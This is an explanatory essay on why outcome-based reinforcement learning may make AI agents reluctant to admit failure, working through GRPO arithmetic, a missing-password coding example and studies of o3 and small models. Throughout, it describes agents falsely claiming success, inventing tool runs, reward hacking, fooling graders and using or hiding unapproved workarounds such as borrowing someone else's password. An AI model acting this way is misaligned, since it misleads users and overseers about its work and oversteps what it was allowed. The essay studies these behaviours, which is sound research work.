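# Why outcome-based reinforcement learning makes agents reluctant to admit failure

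## How agents are trained on outcomes, and what admitting failure means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a browser or a booking system, so that it can carry out tasks as well as write about them. Developers train many agents by outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program tests whether the result is right, and training makes the model's behaviour in that attempt more likely if the result passed and less likely if it failed. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) describes the method as rewarding a model solely for the correctness of its final answer. The reward does not depend on how the model reached the answer or on what it writes about the result afterwards.

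An agent that accurately reports its failure therefore gets the same reward as one that hides it, which is zero. Several research groups suspect that this makes agents reluctant to admit failure. Such agents might keep trying when they should stop, claim success they did not achieve, or get past an obstacle in a way nobody approved. Other researchers attribute the same behaviour to different causes, and which explanation is right depends on details of how the training works.

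### One round of training

A coding agent's task consists of a snapshot of a software project, a description of what is wrong with it, and a program that tests repairs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the training loop in these terms. The model works on the task several times from the same starting point, reading files, running commands and editing code. One complete run, from the prompt to the model's last message, is an attempt (researchers also call it a rollout or a trajectory). Attempts at the same task differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. When an attempt ends, a checker tests the result. For code the checker is usually a test suite, and for mathematics it is a comparison with a known answer. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

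Raw rewards are hard to compare across tasks, since an easy task yields many passes and a hard one few. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by scoring each attempt against the others in its group. From the attempt's reward, $r$, it subtracts the group's average reward, $m$, and it divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, $s$:

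$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

The result, $A$, is the attempt's advantage. If two attempts in a group of eight pass, the average is 0.25, each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing one has about −0.58. The update then changes the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the next round starts with the updated model. Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 16, and *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, gives 32 for its reasoning stage.

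Standard GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage, including the tokens in the closing message. Training therefore changes how the model writes closing messages even when the checker's score doesn't depend on them. A sentence like "all tests pass" becomes more likely when the attempts containing it succeed, and an admission of failure becomes less likely because it comes at the end of a failed attempt.

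When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are equal, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. Developers often filter such tasks out. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building coding tasks, keeps only those with both successful and failed attempts. *GLM-5* did train on mathematics problems that an earlier model always failed, but only those that stronger models could solve. Infeasible tasks, which nobody could complete as given because a tool is broken or an input is missing, will therefore seldom shape the model directly. Its behaviour on them must come mostly from what it learned on other tasks. Training on some problems does affect behaviour on others. When Song and colleagues trained models of seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics, the models' answers became less varied even on problems they had never solved, which had produced no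 updates, as well as on those they had solved.

Training recipes also differ in whether they penalize a model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. The original GRPO includes this penalty, which can help preserve habits that the reward ignores. *GLM-5* removed it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement.

### Why developers reward results

Developers train agents on outcomes mainly because it costs less. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a fully automated pipeline that takes a change programmers have already merged into a public project, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its broken state. The pipeline accepts the resulting checker only if it fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one, and no person has to grade the agent's attempts. *GLM-5* reports more than 10,000 training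 environments built from real software engineering. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) notes that developers of web-search agents also commonly reward only a match with the known answer, for efficiency and scale.

Simple checkers are also harder to fool than a second model trained to judge answers. Guo and colleagues avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Using simple checks for correct answers and a required format, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to improve from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition.

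The Qwen Team concedes that unit tests capture only a small part of what a user wants. That part doesn't normally include an accurate account of a failed attempt.

### A missing password and five endings

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make an integration test pass. Integration tests check whether components work together, in this case a program and its database. The test needs the database password, which is missing. The agent runs the test and gets an authentication error. The attempt can end in five ways.

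| Ending | What the agent does | Its last message | Reward if the checker only runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | Finds setup notes explaining how to create a test password, follows them, and repairs the code | The test passes | 1 |
| Admission of failure | Stops when it finds no permitted way to connect | The test could not run because the password is missing | 0 |
| Silent failure | Edits some code but never gets the test to run | A list of edits, with nothing about the test | 0 |
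| False success claim | Edits some code but never gets the test to run | The test passes | 0 |
| Workaround | Replaces the database with a stand-in that accepts any password, or borrows a password from someone else's files | May or may not mention the replacement | 1, unless the checker catches it |

The agent can only really succeed if it has a legitimate way to get the password. If it doesn't, the task is infeasible and the best the agent can do is admit failure. A workaround isn't necessarily dishonest. If the agent replaces the database, says so, and adds that the test no longer checks the connection, it hasn't done what was asked, but it hasn't misled anyone.

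Whether a workaround earns the reward depends on how the developers built the checker. The Qwen Team points out that test-based rewards for coding usually evaluate only the final state of the project, so they can fail to detect that an agent looked up the original fix or altered the tests. The checker in *CUA-SWE* (2026) is stricter. It copies only permitted edits into a clean version of the project, rebuilds the program and runs the tests there. It also rejects changes to protected test files, so an agent would gain nothing by rewriting them.

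Workarounds can also make an infeasible task affect training. If all eight attempts at the password task fail, the task doesn't change the model. If one of the eight passes the checker with a workaround, that attempt has an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven have about −0.38 each, no matter how candid their last messages are.

### Failing, misreporting and not knowing

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool-using agent can fail twice, first when the tool fails and again when the agent reports a result it never observed. In the example, the agent may have no control over the missing password, but it does control what it reports. To study the report separately, Zhu and colleagues wrote 100 tasks in which the tool has already failed and the model can see the error before it answers. They note that a crashed test runner does not justify saying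 that the tests pass. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by looking only at failed attempts and measuring how often the model acknowledges the failure. This separates candour about failure from skill at the task, since either can change without the other.

A pass-or-fail reward does not distinguish an agent that admits failure from one that falsely claims success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 1,730 failed customer-service attempts by their closing messages. In 36% the agent falsely claimed success, in 44% it acknowledged failure, and the rest were unclear. All received a reward of 0. An agent can also receive a reward of 1 for reaching the right end state while breaking the required procedure. Cao and colleagues, whom Advani cites, studied this "corrupt success" and found violations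 in 27% to 78% of the successes recorded on one benchmark.

A false report may be an honest mistake. An agent might run the wrong test command, see no errors and conclude that the job is done, in which case it needs better checking. If it sees an authentication error and still reports that the job is done, the problem is what it does with a failure it has already found. Silence is even harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues state that they cannot determine from their measurements whether a silent model missed its error or recognised it and left it out. They also found that disclosure can fail when the model checks its answer, starts a report or completes the admission. Zhu and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by placing the error in the prompt, although the model may still not have taken it into account. Stronger evidence would be a model whose own reasoning mentions the failure before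 its final message omits it.

### What the grader examines

The discussion so far assumes a checker, but developers also use models as graders. Whether the grader reads what the agent writes makes a large difference.

A grader that inspects only the final state might run a test, query a database or compare a number. In the password example, it gives the admission, the silent failure and the false claim of success all 0. These scores don't directly favor the false claim over the admission, but they do discourage stopping, because another try or a workaround might still pass.

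When no test can settle whether work is good, as with a slide deck or a piece of advice, developers have a grader read and score it. Guo and colleagues used a program to check answers to mathematics problems, but for general requests they used a learned grader that scored helpfulness from the final summary alone. A convincing false statement can raise the reward from such a grader. Advani tested five language models as judges of whether agents had completed their tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated attempts containing confident completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, regardless of what had actually happened. Those judges were evaluating finished agents, not assigning rewards in training, so the result shows that false claims could be rewarded but not how much agents learn to exploit this during training.

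Many graders fall in between. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares several that apply written criteria to an agent's work. One of them, AutoRubric, reads the record of the agent's actions, including what the tools returned, but cannot open the files the agent produced. The paper's own grader, Gandalf, opens the files and runs code on them, and it also receives the agent's final message. The record can also be wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a reward computed from a logged summary can credit work the agent never did. So for each training set-up, one has to ask whether a false statement from the agent could have changed its score.

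### Four explanations and what divides them

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the incentive explanation, that when only success earns a reward, admitting failure always does worse than a long-shot attempt. Feng and colleagues propose that the reward leaves failure reports largely unconstrained, so small chance events in a training run determine whether and how a model reports failure. The grader explanation is that models learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, including persuasive claims and workarounds the checker cannot detect. The remaining explanation attributes the reluctance to prompts, tools and earlier training rather than the outcome reward. Zhu and colleagues provide some support for this, having reduced false success claims from 22.8% to 9.3% of responses just by adding an instruction to be transparent.

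These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions, which researchers could test by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the reward. If the incentive explanation is right, the model should admit failure less often when the reward depends only on success. If reports are left to chance, admissions should rise in some runs and fall in others. If prompts and tools are the cause, admissions should hardly change. If the grader explanation is right, false claims should become more common mainly where claims can influence the score.

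It also matters whether the agent knows it failed. The idea that a model is working to satisfy a grader fits much better when the model notes the missing password in its reasoning and then reports a passing test than when it never notices the problem. The incentive explanation does not require this knowledge, since training can make admissions rarer whether or not the model recognizes that it failed.

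It is unclear whether deployed models behave this way, because much of the controlled evidence comes from small models on short tasks. Feng and colleagues, for example, ran most of their experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving arithmetic puzzles, and they say they cannot tell how common the effect is in deployed systems.

Finally, researchers can test what reverses the behaviour. If rewarding an agent for admitting failure brings the admissions back, then reward can control them, but this doesn't prove that reward removed them in the first place. If adding a sentence to the prompt is enough to bring them back, the agent could report its failures all along.

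## The view that the reward makes admitting failure a losing choice

In April 2025 the nonprofit research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Its report, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, describes how o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside the chat. Transluce also compared several OpenAI models and found that the o-series models, which include o3, made up code runs more often than the GPT-series models.

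Transluce offered several explanations, one of which concerns outcome rewards. If training rewards correct answers and gives nothing for admitting failure, a model that can't solve a problem does best to guess, because a guess is sometimes right.

The comparison between the two families fits this explanation but can't prove it. OpenAI says in its safety report on o3 and o4-mini that it trained the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). But the families differ in other ways, and we can't tell what a model's graders rewarded just from knowing that it was trained with reinforcement learning.

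The incentive argument explains why a model carries on when it should stop much better than it explains why the model misdescribes the result. If o3 guesses at a number, the guess may be right, but adding that a laptop computed it doesn't make the number more likely to be right. *OpenAI's o3*, a newsletter essay from Interconnects, speculates that training may have rewarded successful uses of tools and that a fake use sometimes passed as a real one. In that case, o3 learned to invent tool use because the invention itself was rewarded, which is a different mechanism from guessing.

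### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can raise a student's score but never lower it. They then imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that guesses gets the higher score, although anyone relying on the answers would prefer the other.

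The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a short proof that when a model doesn't know which answer the grader will accept, some guess scores higher on average than abstaining. Abstaining, for instance by saying "I don't know", scores 0 whatever the right answer is. Some other response must score 1, and the number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one of them has a chance above zero of being right and therefore an average score above 0. This holds however small the chance is. A guess that is right one time in a thousand scores 0.001 points on average.

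Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the other 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. Ranking the two by accuracy would favor o4-mini, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

They then told both models how the scoring worked, including that only correct answers would count. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Per hundred questions, it gave roughly six more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones, which is an improvement when only accuracy is scored.

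Those figures come from evaluations of finished models, but Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with how developers choose between models. They claim that developers select data, architectures and algorithms by benchmark scores, so a method that makes a model more candid appears to make it worse. They tested this with a simple fix, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. On Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the fix lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When each error was penalized by one point, the fix raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

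Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, scores a software repair by whether it passes the project's tests, so an incorrect repair gets the same score as an admission of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still has a better expected score than admitting uncertainty whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

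Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes the connection more direct, because the score is the training signal. Mehul Damani, a researcher at MIT, says in MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that standard training gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know". A lucky guess gets the same reward as careful reasoning. Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way and found that its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it was right, got worse. Unlike the SimpleQA comparison, this is evidence about training itself. But it concerns confidence in answers to questions and mathematics problems, and a model can be overconfident about an answer without misreporting a failure it has observed.

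That difference matters more for agents than for quiz-takers. In a quiz the answer is the whole output, so guessing and sounding sure tend to go together. A coding agent hands over its edits to the project and a message about them. Guessing at the edits may produce code that passes the test, but saying that the test passes doesn't affect the result. An agent could therefore hand in its best guess, say that it probably doesn't work, and get the same reward as an agent that hands in the same edits and claims they work. The exam argument explains why an agent would hand in something, but not why it would claim success.

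### The break-even point

How much would an admission have to be worth before it became the better choice? Let $p$ be the chance that an agent succeeds if it keeps working. Success earns 1, failure earns 0, and stopping to admit failure earns a credit, $a$. Trying is then worth, on average,

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

and admitting is worth $a$. Admitting pays better only if $a > p$. Ordinary outcome rewards set $a$ to 0, so admitting never pays better, and it draws level only when success is impossible.

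Developers can also leave admissions at 0 and charge a penalty, $L$, for a wrong result. Trying is then worth $p - (1-p)L$, which is more than 0 as long as

$$L < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The penalty needed to discourage a try rises steeply with the chance of success.

| Chance of success if the agent tries | Credit above which admitting pays better | Penalty above which admitting pays better |
|---|---|---|
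| 5% | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 9 |

Kalai and colleagues show that the two schemes create the same incentive, since a penalty of $L$ for errors has the same effect on the choice as a credit of $L/(1+L)$ for abstaining. They trace the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, which penalized errors so that a system would abstain when unsure. They add the step of stating the scoring in the question, so that the prompt specifies how confident the model must be to answer.

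When GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer, about 6 of every 62 additional answers were right. A small penalty, just over roughly 0.1 points per error, would therefore have made declining the better policy on the questions it had been leaving blank. This estimate is rough because the instruction may also have changed its answers to other questions.

If the coding agent with the missing database password has a 5% chance of finding a permitted way to connect, a credit of 0.06 for admitting failure would make stopping the better choice. But developers usually set one credit for many tasks, and a credit of 0.5 would also make it better for the agent to give up on a difficult bug that it had a 40% chance of fixing. The rule does at least make the incentive explanation testable, since researchers can train models with credits above and below the break-even point and see whether behaviour changes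 there.

The rule assumes that the agent must choose between trying and admitting, as a student does with a blank on an exam paper. Agents can often do both. The coding agent can attempt a repair, run the test and report what happened. If it admits failure only after a failed try, its average reward is

$$p + (1-p)a$$

Trying first and admitting failure only if the attempt fails earns at least as much as giving up at once or trying without ever admitting failure. Once the test has clearly failed, a false claim of success earns 0 and an admission earns $a$. The admission therefore earns more whenever $a$ is above zero, in principle even at 0.01, provided the grader can recognise an admission.

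If admitting failure earns no credit, then once the agent has no chance of success, an admission earns the same reward as a false claim of success. Ordinary outcome rewards therefore make giving up a losing choice only while success is still possible, which is a weaker result than the usual statement of the incentive argument suggests.

We also can't predict what a model will do just from knowing the best choice under a scoring rule. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the prompt, the four models they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, abstained more as the stakes rose. Yet with penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Describing the incentive accurately only partly overrode whatever habits the models had from training.

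### Eight attempts at one task

Kalai and colleagues' proof is about a test-taker that knows the scoring rule and picks the best response, but a model in training needn't reason this way. GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same task, changes the model's behaviour after the attempts are made, so the incentive can affect the model only through the algorithm's arithmetic.

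Suppose the password task is feasible because the project does contain the setup notes. Of the agent's eight attempts, two succeed and say so, four fail but claim success, and two fail and admit it. The checker runs the test and ignores the messages, so the group's average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting this average from each attempt's reward gives its advantage.

| Ending | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
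|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and says "done" | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Fails and says "done" | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| Fails and admits it | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The table leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the numbers but neither their signs nor their proportions.

A theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) implies that a success reinforces even irrelevant filler, because every word in an attempt receives the same advantage. In total, messages that say "done" receive +1.5 − 1.0 = +0.5, and admissions receive −0.5. The credit favours "done" even though the grader read none of the messages.

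*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1, which always sum to zero within each group. Before scaling, each failed attempt gets minus the group's success rate, so admitting failure is penalized more on tasks the model usually solves. Each admission would receive −0.75 if six of the eight attempts had succeeded, compared with −0.25 if two had. A group in which all eight fail produces no update, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) also notes. A model would therefore have to learn to hide failure on tasks it sometimes solves and carry the habit over to tasks where every attempt fails.

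### Why the tally overstates the push towards false claims

All six failed attempts in the table have an advantage of −0.25, whether they end in a claim or an admission. This is because, as *MulFeRL* (2026) shows, GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards only favours attempts that passed over attempts that failed. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the reward teaches agents to lie, despite the figures of +0.5 and −0.5.

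A more technical problem is that the total measures how much credit each kind of message receives, not how much the model's habits change. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that GRPO, averaged over many large groups, credits each word by how much it changes the chance of success. Nothing the agent writes after its last edit can affect the test, so training should, on average, make its closing message neither more nor less likely.

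This is consistent with the theorem about filler, because it describes a single attempt, while the theorem describes the average over many. The eight attempts can show how the pushes cancel. Suppose that after a failed test the agent claims success two thirds of the time and admits failure one third of the time, matching the four claims and two admissions in the table. Making one message less likely makes the other more likely, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. The standard update also moves a rare message more than a common one, because its effect is proportional to the probability the model gave to the alternative, which is 1/3 for a claim and 2/3 for an admission.

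$$\underbrace{4 \times 0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}_{\text{against claims}} \;=\; \underbrace{2 \times 0.25 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}_{\text{against admissions}} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The effects of the four claims and the two admissions cancel out. The successful attempts don't change this if the agent always says "done" after a passing test, because training can't make it any more likely to say so in those cases.

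The cancellation is exact only on average. If the six failed attempts had contained three claims and three admissions, the same calculation would have favoured claims. With five claims and one admission, it would have favoured admissions. Real groups are small, and the proof leaves out some parts of the algorithm, such as the limit on how far one update can move the model. Chance differences in sampling can therefore change how a model reports failure, and this is the starting point of Feng and colleagues' explanation.

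For the reward to push steadily towards false claims, something else has to happen, and one possibility is spillover from successful attempts. Suppose the agent writes halfway through an attempt, "I can't connect to the database, so I'll stop here." That sentence does lower the chance of success, because it ends the search for the setup notes. Training should therefore make it rarer, and make "let me try the configuration folder" more common. But the model uses the same parameters to write its closing message. If it doesn't sharply distinguish giving up early from reporting a real failure, learning to avoid the first could make it avoid the second. Confident wording that goes with productive work could likewise carry over to work that came to nothing. This is plausible, but only training experiments can show how strong the effect is.

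Alternatively, false claims may be able to fool the grader. Suppose one of the four false claims in the table fools it and earns a 1. The group's average reward rises to 3/8, or 0.375. The accepted claim now has an advantage of +0.625 and the three rejected ones have −0.375 each, so failed attempts that claim success average −0.125. Those that admit failure get −0.375. The gap of 0.25 equals the rate at which false claims fooled the grader. The message now changes the reward, so the push towards false claims no longer cancels out.

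The researchers Halstead and Westover describe such a case. They collected requests that led o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, to claim it had done work beyond its abilities. They argue that a grader without access to the model's reasoning would give its highest rating to an answer that falsely claims the work was done. They add that lying raises the reward only as long as the output still looks right. A false claim about an integration test wouldn't raise the reward if the checker runs the test, but a false claim to have read twenty reports before writing a summary might well raise it if the grader sees only the summary.

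### Why stopping never pays more than continuing

The argument is on firmer ground with persistence, because the decision to keep going does affect whether the agent succeeds. Suppose the password agent has just seen the authentication error, and that each further search has a 2% chance of turning up a permitted way to connect. If it stops, it gets 0. If it searches once more and then stops, it gets 0.02 on average. If the searches are independent, twenty of them are worth

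$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

and fifty are worth about 0.64. As long as a search costs nothing, the agent never does better by stopping. If the password can't be found at all, every search is worth 0 and so is stopping. The reward then gives the agent no reason to search, but it also gives it no reason to stop.

Discounting, which makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones, doesn't make admitting failure the better choice, because a discounted chance of success is still worth more than nothing. A penalty for each search can. If every search lost the agent 0.03 points, a 2% chance of earning 1 point would no longer be worth taking. Many training set-ups limit the length of an attempt, which forces the agent to stop eventually but doesn't reward it for stopping sooner. An agent that gives up after the first error and one that runs out of time both receive 0.

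A credit for admitting failure makes the admission worthwhile, but it doesn't make the agent admit failure any sooner. If the agent can collect the credit now or after one more search, searching first is worth $0.02 + 0.98a$, which is more than $a$ for any credit below 1. To get an agent to stop at a sensible point, developers would have to penalize extra steps or reduce the credit for late admissions. With a credit of 0.5, for example, one more search raises the expected reward by only 0.01, so a penalty slightly above that would be enough to stop the agent.

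GRPO's arithmetic supports this reasoning. Suppose four of eight attempts stop at the authentication error and the other four keep searching, and two of those four find the setup notes. The average reward is again 0.25. The attempts that kept searching receive 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1.0 in total, and those that stopped receive −1.0. Unlike the effect in the tally of closing messages, this one does not average out, because continuing raised the chance of success from zero to one half. It also doesn't depend on spillover or on fooling the grader.

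The uniform advantage also rewards useless persistence along with useful persistence. This problem motivates both *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, and *TACO* (2026), a method for agents that use tools. If the password agent makes thirty pointless searches before it opens the setup notes, all thirty receive the same positive advantage. Averaging over many attempts should remove credit from searches that never help, but some may remain in a limited training run, in which case the agent learns to search aimlessly as well as to persist.

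Developers want agents to persist, for example by looking for the setup notes, and an agent that gave up at every error message would be useless. But a pass-or-fail reward encourages an agent to keep searching as long as it has any chance of success, even when a user might well prefer to hear after five minutes that the password is missing.

### A workaround earns the same point

An agent that keeps searching will eventually find routes nobody intended, such as the stand-in database, which earns a reward of 1 from a checker that only runs the test.

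Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of connecting properly and a 90% chance of building a stand-in that passes the test. The legitimate attempt is then worth 0.05, the stand-in 0.90 and an admission of failure 0. If the developers improve the checker so that it rejects a share $c$ of the stand-ins that would otherwise pass, the stand-in is worth $0.9(1-c)$. That is still more than the legitimate attempt is worth until $c$ exceeds about 94%, and more than admitting failure is worth unless the checker catches every stand-in.

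Better detection alone therefore doesn't make admitting failure the best choice when it earns nothing, but adding a penalty for getting caught can. If the checker catches half of the stand-ins that run correctly, and the penalty for each one caught is more than 1 point, the agent scores better on average by admitting failure. If the checker catches only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 9 points. This is the earlier break-even rule, with the chance of slipping past the checker in place of the chance of success.

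How common a workaround is within the group also matters. Suppose that in a group of eight, one attempt repairs the code properly, three use a stand-in, and four admit failure. Half the group passes, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each admission has −0.5. The three stand-ins receive +1.5 in total, and the real repair receives +0.5. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) describes this effect for mathematics problems, where a form of solution that recurs within the group collects more total credit because it appears more often. Every form there is correct, so the only worry is that the model's solutions will become less varied. With a checker that accepts stand-ins, the most common way of passing may be one the developers never wanted, and it may well be the most common because it is easier than the real repair.

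The four admissions receive a total of −2.0. In this group, the agents that failed were those that stopped when they found the password missing, so training discourages stopping at the obstacle and encourages working around it. Choosing the stand-in raises the chance of passing, so the effect doesn't depend on spillover, as with persistence.

The two tendencies have appeared together in at least one model. Interconnects reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that o3 could work independently for longer than any other model at the time, and that it also tended to "hack" its scores. The incentive argument would predict this, but a model might also find more workarounds simply because it is more capable.

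The reward still doesn't explain why an agent would hide a workaround. If the checker ignores the final message, an agent that writes "I replaced the database with a stand-in, so this test no longer checks the connection" gets the same reward of 1 as an agent that writes "the test passes". Hiding the workaround increases the reward only when a grader reads the message and would lower the score because of what the agent disclosed.

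## The view that outcome rewards leave failure reports to chance

According to the incentive view, admissions of failure should become rarer even when the checker ignores closing messages, because the pressure to keep trying also affects what agents report. Feng and colleagues argue instead that such a reward leaves reports to chance, so two runs of the same training can produce one model that usually admits failure and another that seldom does.

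An idealised version of training shows why admissions need not fall. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, restate a known result about the best policy a model can reach when training penalizes it for moving away from its starting copy. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting probability of a response $y$, $r(y)$ its reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained probability is then

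$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the probabilities of two responses with the same reward by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. Suppose that on the password task a model initially succeeds in 20% of attempts, admits failure in 50% and falsely claims success in 30%, and that $e^{1/\beta}$ is 10. After training, it succeeds in 71% of attempts, admits failure in 18% and falsely claims success in 11%. Admissions are much rarer overall only because failures are rarer, and the model still admits five out of eight failures. Feng and colleagues therefore count admissions only among failed attempts.

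Real training falls short of this ideal because it moves in small steps, often without the penalty, and uses the same parameters for every task. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a checker that wrongly accepted certain answers, and found that learning on one problem shifted the model's answers to others. This effect disappeared when they gave each problem its own parameters. The shifts were systematic, in that a wrong answer the checker accepted on many problems did better than one it accepted on few. Shared parameters can therefore let a habit drift, but they can also transfer a consistent pressure from one kind of attempt to another, and experiments are needed to find out which happens to failure reports.

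### The same training, twenty times

The study's main task is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. A program can check the answer exactly.

Feng and colleagues first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to report failure by fine-tuning it on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. To make each failure report, they had a model search for a target it couldn't reach, stopped it after at least eight tries, and added a short ending that admitted the failure. They then trained the fine-tuned model for 300 steps with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each step used eight attempts at each of four puzzles. The reward depended only on task success, not on whether the model reported failure, and there was no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

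They repeated this 20 times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the puzzles and the random choice of words. They then gave each model the same 20 test puzzles, with 24 attempts at each. The share of failures that a model admitted ranged from 0.257 to 0.903 across the 20 runs, while the share of attempts that solved the puzzle stayed between 0.340 and 0.490. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate, and models that solved more puzzles admitted neither a larger nor a smaller share of their failures.

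Training hardly changed the average rate of admitting failure. The starting model admitted 0.677 of its failures and the 20 trained models averaged 0.628, with ten runs above the starting model and ten below. If the reward reliably taught models to hide failure, most of the runs should have ended below. However, the results varied too much for 20 runs to rule out that the reward lowers the rate by about 0.1 on average.

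When the models didn't admit failure, they either stopped silently or claimed success. False success claims made up 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run. In one example with a target of 10, the model wrote "Yes!" and a verification, and submitted an expression that equals 15.

The choice of test puzzles could have exaggerated the spread, since they were all ones on which the starting model had failed and said so. But admissions still ranged from 0.12 to 0.88 on 80 other puzzles. The detector could also have exaggerated the spread. It looks for particular phrases, such as "unable to find", so a model that only changes its wording can appear to have stopped admitting failure. The broadest detector cut the standard deviation from 0.185 to 0.113, which suggests that wording accounts for much of the variation but far from all of it.

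Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, with a task of finding the shortest route through a small grid, and with PPO, a different training algorithm.

| Setting | Runs | Share of failures admitted | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.340–0.490 |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.375–0.492 |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.460–0.610 |
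| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, PPO | 8 | 0.673–0.814 | 0.227–0.263 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.150–0.561 |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.302–0.619 |

The contrast between stable skill and unstable reporting is clearest in the small models. At 7B, false success claims ranged from 2% to 59% of failures, a far wider range than at 1.5B, but the solve rate also varied a lot, so the runs differed in more than honesty.

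The 32B model was never fine-tuned on failure reports. Instead, a sentence in the prompt asked it to report failure. Before reinforcement learning, it reported about 64% of its failures with that sentence and none without it. Its reporting varied after reinforcement learning, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on a newly taught habit. But there were only eight runs, and the phrase detector missed many admissions. After a correction based on blind readings of the responses, the reporting rates ranged from 0.173 to 1.000.

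The instability isn't universal either. In three runs of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, admissions stayed high throughout.

### Rounding errors and saved states

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Feng and colleagues used this to make the smallest change to training they could. They varied how many of the 32 attempts in each training step the computer processed at once. The choice would not affect the update in exact arithmetic, but in practice it changes the rounding. With the seed and the puzzles fixed, six ways of splitting the attempts produced admission rates from 0.186 to 0.848 and solve rates from 0.327 to 0.463. Repeating a run with the same split reproduced its results exactly in all five tries.

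Rounding can have such a large effect because the model generates its own training data. A tiny difference in one update eventually changes a word in a later attempt, that attempt feeds into the next update, and the two runs diverge. The solve rate diverges less, presumably because the reward keeps correcting it. The reward falls when a run gets worse at solving puzzles, but not when it gets worse at reporting failures.

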